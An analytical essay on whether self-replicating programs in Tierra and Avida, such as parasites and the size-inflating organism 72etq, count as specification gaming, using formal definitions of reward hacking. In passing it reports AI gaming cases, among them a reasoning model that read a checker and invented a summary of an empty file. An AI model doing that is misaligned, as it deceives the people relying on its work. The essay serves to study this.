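# Is self-replication in artificial life worlds an objective that can be gamed?

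## Tierra, Avida and the question of an unstated objective

In artificial life worlds such as Tierra and Avida, short programs called digital organisms copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for memory and processor time on a simulated computer. Researchers have used these worlds since the early 1990s to study evolution under controlled, repeatable conditions. In their basic form, neither world includes a score for what its organisms do, but organisms that copy themselves more successfully still become more common. Some succeed in ways their designers did not foresee, for instance by running another organism's copying code instead of carrying their own. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use the term specification gaming for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. It is unclear whether the term applies when nobody has written down an objective.

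### How a program copies itself

Thomas Ray, the biologist who made Tierra, started it with a single hand-written organism, the "ancestor", which is 80 instructions long and does nothing except reproduce. His paper *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes how it does this. Particular patterns of instructions mark the ancestor's beginning and end. The program searches memory for both patterns and subtracts one address from the other to get its own length. It requests a free block of memory of that length from the simulated operating system and copies its instructions into the block one by one. A "divide" instruction then gives the block its own simulated processor, and the copy starts running as a separate organism. The parent immediately requests memory for its next copy. It executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one, because it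 measures itself only once.

If copying were perfect, memory would fill with copies of the ancestor, so Ray built in errors. About once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, the system flipped a random bit in the copy, and at a lower rate it flipped bits anywhere in memory. Many of these mutations broke the program, but a few left it working and a little faster or slower. Memory was also limited, usually to about 60,000 instructions. After roughly 400,000 executed instructions, some 375 descendants of the ancestor and their unfinished offspring filled 80 per cent of it. From then on, a part of the system called the reaper removed organisms, mostly old ones, to make room.

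Natural selection follows from this by arithmetic. Suppose that one type of organism needs 800 executed instructions to make a copy, that a mutant needs 790, and that every organism gets the same share of processor time. In the time it takes each organism to execute 63,200 instructions, the original type can double 79 times and the mutant 80 times, so the mutant becomes twice as common relative to the original as it was at the start. If memory were unlimited, both types would keep multiplying. If memory is full and both types are removed at the same rate, the mutant's share grows as the original's shrinks, and barring accidents the original dies out. Nobody has to compare the two programs or even know that they differ. *Avida*, an introduction to that software by two of its developers, Ofria and Wilke, quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's general rule that evolution will occur wherever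 there is replication, variation and differential fitness.

The rule does not guarantee that anything interesting will last. Ofria and Wilke describe Steen Rasmussen's earlier Core World, in which self-copying programs seemed to evolve at first but then began copying code into each other, until no proper self-replicator survived. Ray's Tierra has no score, but its design protects organisms from stray copying. They can read and run code anywhere in memory but can write only into blocks that the system has allotted to them.

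### Breeding and natural selection in software

Most people who evolve programs use a method that resembles breeding. In a genetic algorithm, as Ofria and Wilke summarise it, the computer creates random candidate solutions, scores each for quality, keeps a subset chosen largely by score, varies the survivors at random, and repeats the process until a candidate is good enough. The designer writes the fitness function, which is the rule that produces the score. The surrounding software copies the selected candidates, which do not copy themselves.

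*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes artificial from natural selection in software. In artificial selection, human goals decide who reproduces, as when a horse breeder mates the fastest animals. In the paper's software example, a fitness function measures how far a legged robot walks before it falls, and the controllers that travel farthest become the parents of the next generation. In natural selection, the designer sets no target outcome and writes no fitness function. Organisms compete for limited resources, such as the processor cycles they need to copy their code or the storage they need to hold it, and only some last long enough to reproduce. Engineers mostly use artificial selection because they want a particular product, while researchers use natural selection to study evolution itself. In this sense, a world has no objective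 if its code doesn't score what organisms do.

Organisms in a world without an objective still differ in how successfully they leave copies, and that success is their implicit fitness. A genetic algorithm computes a fitness score and uses it to determine which candidates reproduce. In Tierra, organisms reproduce or fail to without any such score, and a researcher who wants one has to calculate it from the result.

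Implicit fitness also has no fixed scale. Taylor points out in *Creativity in Evolution* that an organism's success in winning resources in such worlds depends on the others around it, so its fitness changes as rivals are born and die. A robot walking alone on a track, by contrast, would cover the same distance whatever other robots did. In practice, though, the two kinds of selection are less distinct. In his survey *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2014), Taylor reports the argument that even where organisms copy themselves, the programmer always has to fix some aspects of reproduction in advance. He thinks how much must be fixed depends on how a world divides organism from environment.

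### The two worlds

Ray, a rain-forest ecologist at the University of Delaware, first ran Tierra on the night of 3 January 1990. Levy's *Artificial life* (1992) reports that colleagues at Los Alamos had told Ray to expect years of work, because a random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks it. To try to reduce this problem, Ray used a language of only 32 instructions, in which programs find places in memory by matching patterns instead of by exact address. He also ran Tierra on a simulated computer so that no organism could escape and spread as a virus. Evolution began on the first attempt. Programs of 79 instructions overtook the ancestor, and then a parasite appeared, an organism of 45 instructions that could reproduce only by running a longer neighbour's copying code. Hosts and parasites were soon in an arms race. "In my wildest dreams that was what I wanted," Ray told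 Levy. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray stated a larger aim, to grow diversity and complexity on the model of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new body plans early in the history of animal life, and he conceded that Tierra still fell far short of it.

Avida grew out of an attempt to make Tierra's organisms learn something. In 1992 Chris Adami began giving extra processor time to Tierran programs that solved simple mathematical problems, and in the summer of 1993 Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined him to build a new system. An Avida organism has its own memory, which it extends, fills with a copy of its code and then splits in two. The offspring goes into another cell of the world and kills any organism already there. In the simplest experiments, every organism runs at the same speed and no behaviour is scored. But researchers often reward set tasks, and Avida's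 default environment rewards nine logic operations by raising an organism's merit, a multiplier on its processor time. Avida has had such rewards from the start. *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* (Adami and Brown, 1994) describes experiments in which a program received 100 extra units of time for outputting the sum of two numbers it had read, when the average allotment was 30. Smaller bonuses for reading and writing numbers led up to this task. Even in these experiments, the designers do not choose which organisms reproduce, so a program that adds numbers perfectly but cannot copy itself leaves no descendants.

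Tierra and Avida both began with a working self-replicator, but more recent worlds do without one. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas and colleagues showed that self-replicators tend to arise when random programs interact and modify one another, with no explicit measure of fitness. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues added tasks to a world of this type. They filled it with about half a million random programs, each 32 bytes long, and let pairs run as one joined piece of code, so that copying happened only if the code itself did it. Correctly evaluating an assigned polynomial raised a program's chance of being selected for an interaction from 0.3 to as much as 1.

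The designers had built in a reward for arithmetic, but the first replicators to take over needed all 32 bytes for copying and had no room for it. A program that solved its polynomial but could not replicate was eventually overwritten by one that could. The number of tasks solved fell as the first replicators spread, then recovered when a replicator that needed only a few bytes to copy itself displaced them.

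### From implicit fitness to specification gaming

Ray argued in his 1991 paper that a simulator which copies its organisms for them must also fix the mechanism of selection in advance, and that such artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection. He predicted that freely evolving creatures would discover "means of mutual exploitation and associated implicit fitness functions" that no designer would think of. A fitness function is ordinarily a score written by the breeder, but Ray used the term for something nobody wrote, which raises the question of whether anything is being gamed here.

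Ray also used the phrase in two ways. In the passage just quoted, the functions are plural and arise from what organisms do to one another. Elsewhere Ray writes of "the implicit fitness function" in the singular, and reasons that because Tierra's physical environment is simple, this function would presumably favour creatures that can replicate with less processor time. This second sense is much closer to something a designer has set. The operator can adjust Tierra to favour longer or shorter programs, and Ray told Levy that selection at the outset favours efficiency "towards the size bias we set up". Exploitation came later, once other organisms had become part of the environment. It is natural to ask whether a parasite has cheated if one has the singular sense in mind, but in the plural sense the parasite has helped to change what counts as success.

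Specification gaming comes from a different literature. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their standard example is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm learned by reinforcement, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Full stacking almost never happens by chance, so the original experiment, reported in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov and colleagues, 2017), added rewards for steps along the way, including one for grasping and lifting the first block. Krakovna and colleagues write that one version of that lifting reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the block over, which raised the bottom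 face, and collected the reward without stacking anything.

In this case, the designers wrote a measure but wanted something else, and the behaviour satisfied only the measure. Current work on language models also separates the measure from what was intended. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming when it scores highly on an evaluation function but developers or users did not intend it. In one of the paper's tests, a model had to summarise an article whose file was empty. The model read the checking code, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary.

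Tierra's parasite is harder to classify. It is an exploit if the word means any evolved use, unforeseen by the designer, of a rule or another organism, with no blame implied. There are three possible answers to what it might be gaming.

The parasite may be gaming replication itself. On this view, leaving copies is the real, though unwritten, objective of these worlds, and the parasite reaches it by a shortcut, much as the arm reached its height measure. For this to be gaming, implicit fitness would have to count as an objective that somebody specified. The parasite would also have to meet that objective only nominally, but its copies are as real as its host's.

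The gap may instead lie between the designers' rules and what they hoped those rules would produce. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" to include the environment in which an agent learns as well as its reward. In that sense, Tierra's rules for memory and processor time are a specification, and the growing complexity Ray wanted is the intended outcome. Leaving out a score also served that aim, since Taylor notes that many in the field regard avoiding an explicit fitness function as a key to open-ended evolution, the kind that keeps producing new forms without levelling off. He adds that every Tierra run eventually reached a stasis in which only neutral variations appeared, which looks like a failure to produce what Ray hoped for. Parasites fit this answer less well, because they were among the results that pleased Ray most.

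Another possible answer is that the exploits don't game anything. A parasite breaks no rule of its world and has no score to maximize, so asking whether it has cheated would be a category error. This answer is easiest to defend for Tierra and much harder to defend for an Avida run in which the designers reward a task, because that run has an explicit score.

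## What evolved in Tierra, and which rules it exploited

The evidence about Tierra's parasites comes mostly from watching runs. Ray chose the settings, placed an ancestor in memory, let the system execute hundreds of millions or billions of instructions, and then looked at what had become common. The software saved the code of successful organisms to disk, where he could read it line by line. He could also put two organisms into a fresh memory with mutation switched off and see which one lasted. This evidence is strong on mechanism, because the code shows what each instruction does and which rule of the system makes it possible. It is weaker on how regularly the same things happen. Ray (1998) acknowledges in the software's manual, *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator*, that only one run, of a billion instructions, had been analyzed closely enough to reveal the details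 of the arms race between parasites and hosts.

Ray described what evolved in Tierra in an ecologist's vocabulary, with words such as "parasite", "social" and "cheater". He conceded that biologists with other training would probably notice other familiar things in the same runs. The name "cheater" suggests that something improper has happened, but the code shows only which organism's processor executes which instructions.

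### The slicer and the reaper

Tierra's slicer keeps the organisms in a circular queue and lets each one execute a small batch of instructions, its slice, per turn. The operator can make all slices equal or make them grow with an organism's size raised to a chosen power. For an organism of size s and a power p, the slice is c·sᵖ instructions, where c is a constant. To reproduce, an organism has to execute about k·s instructions, where k is the number it executes for each instruction it copies (roughly ten for the ancestor). It therefore needs about (k/c)·s¹⁻ᵖ turns to make one copy.

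If the power is zero, all slices are equal, and a program half as long needs half as many turns, so selection favours small organisms. If the power is one, s drops out of the formula, and Ray called this setting size-neutral. Above one, longer programs need fewer turns, so selection favours them. But k stays in the formula at every setting, so a program that needs less processor time for its length to copy itself always has an advantage. Ray's *Complex Structures* (1995), an account of later runs, also states that the operator can change how size matters, but selection always acts on the processor time a program uses.

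Ray added the reaper to keep the system from locking up when memory filled. It kills the organism at the top of a second queue, which newborns join at the bottom. An organism moves up one place when it executes an instruction that causes an error, unless the organism ahead of it has made more errors. It moves down one place when it successfully executes either of two instructions that are hard to execute without error. According to Ray, this makes fundamentally flawed programs rise to the top and die while vigorous ones live longer, although the risk of death still grows with age.

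Both rules have built-in biases, which Ray knew about, but neither is based on offspring. The slicer allocates time by size, and the reaper selects organisms to kill by errors and age. An organism that never reproduces gets its slices like any other.

### What the size setting did

When selection favored small size, organisms shrank from 80 instructions to between 22 and 30, in as little as 300 million executed instructions. They shrank fastest at about one copying mutation every four generations. At twice that rate or more, the population became unstable and often died out. At about one mutation every eight or 16 generations, evolution was slower, but more size classes coexisted, many of them parasites.

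The smallest organism that could still copy itself without help had 22 instructions. It made its first copy in 146 processor cycles, 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor, which needed 839. The savings came from its labels and its copying code. Of the ancestor's 80 instructions, 48 serve only as labels, in groups of four. The 22-instruction organism has just five labels, each a single instruction, and one of them marks both the end of the program and the bottom of the copying loop. It has no separate copy routine, and it executes six instructions for each one it copies instead of ten. Its "divide" instruction comes so early in the program that it fails the first time round, which counts as an error in the reaper's queue, but the organism still became common.

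The rule here is that a program's slice of processor time doesn't grow in proportion to its size, which favours small programs. Ray used this bias deliberately. He wanted a simple, objective measure of how far evolution had gone in a run, and chose efficiency, judged by program length and the cycles needed for one copy. Selection pushed in the direction he was measuring, so it is hard to find a difference here between what the rule favoured and what he wanted from it.

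Even so, runs that differed only in their random numbers stopped at different program lengths, some at 22 instructions and others at 27 or 30. Ray first explained this as evolution getting stuck at solutions that no small change could improve. *Complex Structures* complicates that explanation with eight runs of a revised instruction set, in which an 82-instruction ancestor shrank to between 23 and 43 instructions. Most of the longer survivors used fewer cycles per instruction copied. The 43-instruction program used 3.33 cycles per instruction, the 23-instruction programs about 5, and the ancestor 8.39. But the 43-instruction program needed 143 cycles to copy itself in full, while a 24-instruction program needed only 95. Which program had evolved further depends on the measure, and Ray calculated both measures afterwards. An observer who tried to infer the objective from the end of a single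 run would get a different answer from each run.

The longest runs used the size-neutral setting. Ray also let organisms search up to 10,000 instructions away for matching patterns, so that large programs could evolve if there was some advantage in being large. For between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, programs with lengths in the eighties dominated. Then, within one or two million instructions, programs of about 400 to 800 took over, and Ray never saw such a population move to a smaller or substantially larger range. He gave no reason for the jump. A power of one stops the slicer from favouring any size, but size can evidently still bring other advantages.

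When the slicer favoured large organisms, programs usually grew steadily, then levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions. In one run they grew past 23,000 instructions, apparently without limit. Ray noted that the growing programs were not simply copies of one program laid end to end.

Growth in program length could also kill a population. Ray reported two populations that died out after long periods, shortly after the dominant organisms had moved from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. He explained that copying errors came at a fixed rate per instruction while the programs grew about tenfold. At one error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, roughly one in 12 to one in 31 copies of an 80-instruction program contains an error, compared with roughly a third to two thirds of the copies of a 1,000-instruction program. In one of these populations, the last organisms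 able to reproduce had only sterile offspring. Longer programs had displaced shorter ones by ordinary competition, but the resulting population could not sustain itself.

### The 45-instruction parasite

Tierra's best-known exploit can begin with one flipped bit. Labels in a Tierran program are short sequences made from two do-nothing instructions, written here as 0 and 1. A jump or call instruction is followed by the label it needs with the 0s and 1s swapped, and the system searches outward through memory for the nearest match. In the ancestor, the label 1100, at instructions 40 to 43 (counting from zero), marks the start of the copy routine, and 1110 marks the end of the whole program.

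Instruction 42 is the first of the two zeros in the label 1100. If a mutation flips its lowest bit, the label becomes 1110, the same as the end marker. When the mutant searches forward for its end, it stops too soon and calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80. It then requests a block of 45 instructions and copies only instructions 0 to 44 into it. The mutation has also destroyed the label on the mutant's own copy routine, so the mutant already depends on a neighbour's routine to make this short copy.

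The offspring is the parasite. It can find its beginning and its end, and its actual length is 45. It requests memory correctly and then calls the copy routine, labelled 1100, which it doesn't have. If there is a full-length organism within the search limit, generally 200 to 400 instructions, the system finds the label there and the parasite's processor starts executing that host's code. The copy routine uses whatever addresses and length are in the registers, small stores inside the processor running it. These describe the parasite, so the host's instructions copy the parasite into the block of memory the parasite requested. The routine then returns control to the parasite, which divides.

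The host loses neither code nor processor time, and Ray wrote that it suffers only because the parasite competes with it. But the parasite is a strong competitor where small size is an advantage. It copies 35 fewer instructions than the ancestor, and copying each one takes about ten steps, so it saves about 350 steps per offspring.

Two rules let parasites run another organism's code. The first is that a program's search for a pattern can continue past its own boundary into other organisms. Ray borrowed this kind of search from molecular biology, where proteins bind by the fit of their surfaces rather than by coordinates, to make programs that could survive mutation. The second is that Tierra's memory protection, which Ray meant to keep organisms from destroying one another's code, blocks only writing. The manual lists protection against execution as an option, but it is off in the distributed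 version, partly because every kind of protection uses real computing time. If it were on, a parasite's call into another organism would fail.

It is less clear whether Ray foresaw any of this. Lehman and colleagues, including Ray, write that organisms "unexpectedly exploited" the labels. But in his description of the operating system, Ray predicts that programs will evolve to exploit its features, and he lists parasite and host among the relationships its rules could allow. He published that description after the first runs, so it doesn't prove he foresaw them, but it does show that he regarded such uses of the rules as part of the system's purpose.

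### Hosts and parasites together

Ray tested the parasite's effect on other organisms with mutation switched off. He also had to require exact copies, because parasites copy inaccurately and mix code from different organisms, which is enough to keep evolution going without mutation. He thought this was probably because parasites cannot distinguish living code from the dead code that the reaper leaves in memory.

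Without parasites, and with selection for small size, an organism's survival depended on its length and on how many instructions it executed to copy itself. Organisms of 79 instructions coexisted with organisms of 80 or 81, but organisms of 93 died out in competition with them after about six million executed instructions. An 89-instruction type died out in less than one million executed instructions, because it executed about 40 per cent more than normal to make a copy.

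A parasite's success also depended on how many hosts there were. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copy routine within reach. Their calls failed, each failure counted as an error, and the errors moved them to the top of the reaper's queue. Once these parasites died off, the hosts recovered and the cycle began again, much as in textbook predator-prey models. Ray intended the error rule to remove defective programs. Here it removed parasites that had worked well when hosts were nearby, so whether a parasite counted as defective depended on which other programs were alive.

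In another experiment, Ray started with 20 size classes of self-sufficient organisms. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest classes were left. He then set up the same community again and added the 45-instruction parasite, which cannot reproduce alone. This time 15 host classes survived, along with the parasite. He suggested that this was a "keystone" effect, in which the presence of one species keeps others from crowding each other out. He described only one run of each kind, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

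### Immunity, hyper-parasites and cheaters

Some organisms of 79 instructions resisted the parasite. When Ray put a parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then disappeared, whereas it coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. He did not explain the resistance in detail. Lehman and colleagues say that organisms escaped exploitation when their labels no longer matched the patterns that parasites searched for. Later, a parasite of 51 instructions overcame the resistance of the 79-instruction type, though 14 other parasites of the same length failed.

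Hyper-parasites used parasites' processors to copy themselves. Ray's example has 80 instructions, 19 of which differ from the ancestor's. When its copy routine finishes, it jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the caller. The loop measures the hyper-parasite again and loads its address and length into the registers, so a parasite's processor that has entered the routine copies the hyper-parasite from then on. This works because a processor executes whatever code it reaches, and nothing ties it to the organism for which the system created it. Ray gave no separate purpose for this rule. It follows from the lack of protection against executing another organism's code, which the parasite had also exploited.

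In the run that Ray analysed closely, hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. According to the manual's list of the run's main organisms, the parasite had 31 instructions and had shared the memory with a 69-instruction host. The remaining organisms were closely related, and some that could reproduce only in groups became dominant. These had 61 instructions, about 24 per cent fewer than the ancestor. To return to its own beginning, one of these organisms jumped to a label at the end of its code. If a similar organism lay just before it in memory, the jump landed at the end of that neighbour's code, and execution continued into the beginning of the first organism. Ray thought that selection had favoured this arrangement because it saved space. The organisms had shortened their labels from four instructions to three, which leaves only eight possible patterns, and jumping into one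 another's code let them use some patterns twice.

The manual also describes a second kind of cooperation in the same run, in which one organism's tail and the next one's head formed a label that neither contained alone. It worked only if there was no gap between the two organisms, and Ray was not surprised that the looser arrangement prevailed.

The organisms that Ray called cheaters had 27 instructions and lay between two cooperating neighbours. A jump that would have gone from one neighbour to the next landed in the cheater instead. The cheater loaded its own address and length into the registers, then passed control to the next organism at a point after that organism's self-measurement step. The processor then copied the cheater. Like the first parasite, both cooperators and cheaters relied on labels that match across boundaries and on code that any organism can execute. Ray used labels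 so that programs would go on working after mutation, and that purpose gives no basis for distinguishing cooperation from cheating.

### 72etq and the double slice

In all these cases organisms used one another. An organism that Ray named 72etq also took advantage of the slicer. He found it at the end of a run of fifteen billion instructions, which he did not otherwise examine in detail, and was first interested in its copying loop. The ancestor's loop copies one instruction, subtracts one from a counter, tests whether the counter has reached zero, moves both addresses forward and jumps back to the top. The test and the jump are overhead, which 72etq reduces by copying three instructions on each pass, so that it runs the test and the jump only once for every three instructions copied. Programmers call this "unrolling the loop".

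Ray explained another peculiarity of the loop in an appendix. 72etq has a genome of 36 instructions. It measures itself correctly, then executes a "shift left" instruction, which doubles a number by moving its binary digits one place to the left. It therefore requests a block of 72 instructions for an offspring that needs only 36. In this run Ray had set each organism's slice equal to its size, which the system took to be the size of its block. Each 72etq therefore received 72 instructions per turn, instead of the 36 it would have received in a block that fitted.

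Doubling the number created a problem because it was also the counter for the copying loop. If the counter fell by one for each instruction copied, the loop would copy 72 instructions, including whatever lay beyond the end of the genome. In 72etq the counter falls by two for each instruction copied. Each pass of the loop copies three instructions and makes six subtractions. Five are ordinary, and the sixth comes from an instruction that flips the counter's lowest bit. That bit is always one at this point in the program, so flipping it subtracts one. Twelve passes copy exactly 36 instructions.

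The extra subtractions cost three steps per pass, and Ray's figures show that they were worth it:

| Copying loop | Instructions executed per instruction copied | Relative share of processor time | Effective cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Unrolled loop without the doubling | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 72etq | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The middle row is a calculation to separate the two improvements, since Ray reported no such organism from this run. Unrolling the loop makes copying more efficient, halving the work it takes. The doubling adds slightly to that work, but more than makes up for it by gaining the organism processor time that it would not have received for its true length.

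72etq used the rule that made an organism's time slice proportional to its size. Ray had stated that, at a power of one, the rule was meant to keep an instruction's chance of being executed from depending on its organism's size. This works only if the measured size matches the code an organism actually has to run and copy. Ray had noted that the size of the block "usually corresponds to the size of the genome", but in 72etq it did not. The number in an organism's name is supposed to give its genome length, so the naming software evidently recorded the inflated size too.

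Of all the cases in Ray's papers, this one most resembles the robot arm that raised the bottom of its block without stacking it. In both, the behaviour increases a measured quantity without serving the purpose behind it. But Tierra uses the quantity to share out processor time, not to score success, so whether this counts as specification gaming depends on the definition.

Larger requests fill memory sooner, so the reaper has to remove more organisms from the population. It takes them from the top of its queue regardless of how much memory they hold, so organisms with oversized blocks are not specifically penalized. The same advantage might help explain why programs grew to between 400 and 800 instructions in other size-neutral runs, but Ray did not report whether those programs contained unused space.

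Ray called 72etq a classic example of intricate design in evolution and did not treat it as a fault in the system. He remarked that no human would write code in such a mixed-up style "unless perhaps very intoxicated". He mainly admired the unrolled loop, and presented the double slice as one more adaptation. Doubling a length can also give a correct result. In one run, Ray found organisms that had lost their end markers and calculated their correct length by measuring the distance from their beginning to a label in the middle, then doubling it with the same "shift left" instruction.

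### The behaviour Ray ruled out

The Tierra manual describes three limits on reproduction that Ray used to prevent unwanted behaviour by mutants. An organism cannot produce offspring below a minimum size, 12 instructions in the sample settings, because some mutants tended to spawn large numbers of very small cells. It cannot request more than three times its own size in memory, because a mutant that requested all the memory would cause the reaper to kill organisms on a massive scale. And it cannot divide until it has copied a minimum number of instructions into its offspring's block, 70 per cent of its own size in the sample settings, because mutants would otherwise produce large numbers of empty cells.

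Most of this behaviour was probably damage rather than adaptation. Empty cells contain no program, so a mutant that produces thousands of them gains no working descendants, but it can still cause the deaths of many other organisms. The limits protected the population from accidents that selection alone would not have prevented in time. Ray added no comparable limit against parasites. Under the manual's sample settings, a new run begins with a 45-instruction parasite between two ancestors.

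The last of the three limits is itself an imperfect measure because it counts how many instructions an organism has copied, not where they went. Ray pointed out that an organism could satisfy it by copying all of them to the same spot. The sample value would also have prevented 72etq from ever dividing, because it copies only 36 instructions into a block of 72, or 50 per cent. But Ray gave empty cells as the reason for the limit, and the same manual lists a 72-instruction organism with an unrolled copying loop as "a phenomenal example of optimization through evolution".

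## What has to be present for specification gaming

Tierra's slicer gave 72etq twice the processor time it should have received for its 36 instructions, under a setting that Ray called size-neutral. This looks like specification gaming, but Tierra never scored 72etq for anything. Whether it is specification gaming depends on what counts as a specification and whether a specification must include an objective.

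### The parts of the definition

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without producing the intended outcome. One of their illustrations is a student who copies a classmate's homework. The teacher rewards right answers because she wants the student to learn the material, but the student gives right answers without learning anything. The definition requires a specification, an intended outcome, and behaviour that satisfies the first without producing the second. A student who hands in wrong answers hasn't met the specification. A student who copies a friend's notes when nobody has set homework has no specification to exploit. And if the teacher only wanted a correct answer sheet, copying would produce the outcome she intended.

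On a narrow reading, Tierra has no specification of this kind. Its code fixes how long a slice is, which organism the reaper removes and where an organism may write, but it sets no goal for organisms. Ray hoped for growing diversity and complexity, but he wrote no measure of either. On this reading, no organism in Tierra can game a specification, whatever its code does.

The post's broader sense of "task specification" also includes the training environment. In one of its examples, a bug in the simulator let a simulated robot that was meant to walk hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues trace the underlying problem to the task, which rested on wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics. They add that designers rarely state such assumptions, and that most are details nobody thought of.

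In the broad sense, Tierra has a specification, because Ray chose its slicer, reaper, memory protection and pattern matching to bring something about. But the broad sense adds the environment to the specification and still requires an objective. The sliding robot had the task of walking, and anyone who applies the broad sense to Tierra has to use the designer's purpose as the objective instead. That purpose may be for the whole world, such as growing complexity, or for a single rule, such as keeping the slicer neutral between sizes, and an exploit can defeat one of these purposes while serving the other.

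It can also be hard to tell whether an unforeseen solution has missed the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum from the robot arm that flipped its block to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts and proved pivotal. They concede that they have no objective way to distinguish the two types. They also observe that for people who develop learning algorithms, gaming is a good sign, because it shows that an algorithm can find new ways to reach a stated objective. Ray's delight at his parasites therefore doesn't rule out gaming, since a designer can admire an exploit that misses the intended outcome.

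### Why a constant score cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a closely related idea. They describe both the specification and the intended outcome as reward functions, which assign a number to each action in each state of an environment. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value J is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

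J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the proxy the designer wrote and J₂ is the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the score is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the score is still incomplete because it ignores the kitchen, but it isn't hackable, because no cleaning plan scores higher than one the owner prefers to it.

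Now suppose that every action in every state earns the same reward, c. If each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, with γ less than one, every policy has the value

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

When the proxy reward is constant, all policies tie, so J₁(π) < J₁(π′) is never true, and no true reward can make the pair hackable. Skalse and colleagues note that a constant reward is unhackable with respect to any other, but set the case aside as relatively uninteresting. It is relevant to a world that scores nothing, which also doesn't rank one program above another.

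Their notation also allows such a world to be represented without a reward function. They write an environment as a list of its states, actions, rules of change, starting conditions and discount factor, with a blank for the reward function. Tierra's code arguably leaves that blank unfilled. Hackability is a relation between two reward functions, so it is undefined when one of them is missing. If the blank is filled with a constant, the pair is not hackable. Tierra would run identically under either description.

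### Copies as the proxy and complexity as the true reward

Someone who thinks replication is the real objective of these worlds can use the number of copies left as the proxy reward and complexity as the true reward. The 22-instruction replicator is much shorter than the ancestor and copies itself much faster. If complexity means length, evolution from the ancestor to the shorter program increased copying and reduced complexity, and this one pair of programs is enough to make the two rewards hackable under the definition.

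This assumes that somebody adopted copying as a stand-in for complexity, but the formal result would be the same if nobody had hoped for complexity. Suppose the true reward is the number of do-nothing instructions in a program. The ancestor has many more of them than the 22-instruction replicator, so copying and do-nothing instructions are also a hackable pair, although nobody wanted more do-nothing instructions. The true reward has to come from what the designer intended, because the definition does not determine it.

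The substitution also needs a measure of complexity, and plausible measures give different results for Ray's own cases. Measured by length, 72etq is less than half as complex as the ancestor. But Ray pointed out that an unrolled loop requires more complex code, and he offered 72etq as an example of evolution increasing complexity. For the parasite, the result depends on whether one measures an organism or a community. The parasite is shorter than its host, but more kinds of host survived in Ray's experiment when it was present.

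The formalism also doesn't match Tierra well. Skalse and colleagues describe an agent acting in an environment that changes by fixed rules, and they restrict their results to finite environments and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. In Tierra, the number of copies a program leaves depends on the other programs in memory, which are also evolving. The parasite leaves many copies among hosts and none on its own, so the inequality can't be evaluated for it without first fixing the rest of the population.

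Even when the definition applies, "hackable" is a modest conclusion. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can mix its actions in any proportions, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equally, so almost any pair would qualify. Exceptions exist when the set of policies is finite, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since corrected. Tierra's finite memory allows only a finite number of programs, so the case for hackability has to rest on an actual pair of programs, such as the ancestor and its 22-instruction descendant. Skalse and colleagues also warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

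Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a useful definition should first establish that the proxy was reasonable. If a designer mistakenly rewarded the opposite of what she wanted, training would make things worse, but arguably nobody would call that reward hacking. They therefore require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward under some base policy, an ordinary pattern of behaviour that serves as the starting point. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys when people drive normally. Self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

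For copying to be a proxy for complexity in this sense, the two would have to be positively correlated in some base population. In a Tierra run with equal slices they tend not to be, at least if complexity means length, because shorter programs copy themselves faster. A slicer that favours large organisms could reverse the correlation. Life on Earth has different rules from Tierra, which counts against using it as the base population, even though Ray modelled his hopes on the Cambrian explosion. A constant reward does not qualify as a proxy, because the correlation formula divides by the proxy's standard deviation, which is zero for a constant, so the correlation is undefined.

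### Meaningless, false or true

Gilbert Ryle, who coined the term "category mistake", distinguished claims that make no sense from claims that are false. "Saturday is in bed" makes no sense, because Saturday isn't the sort of thing that could be in bed or out of it. Ryle also described a visitor to a cricket match who learns what each player does and then asks which of them is responsible for the team spirit. Somebody who searches Tierra's slicer, reaper and memory for the part that contains the objective may be making the same mistake. Implicit fitness results from how those parts work together and isn't a further part.

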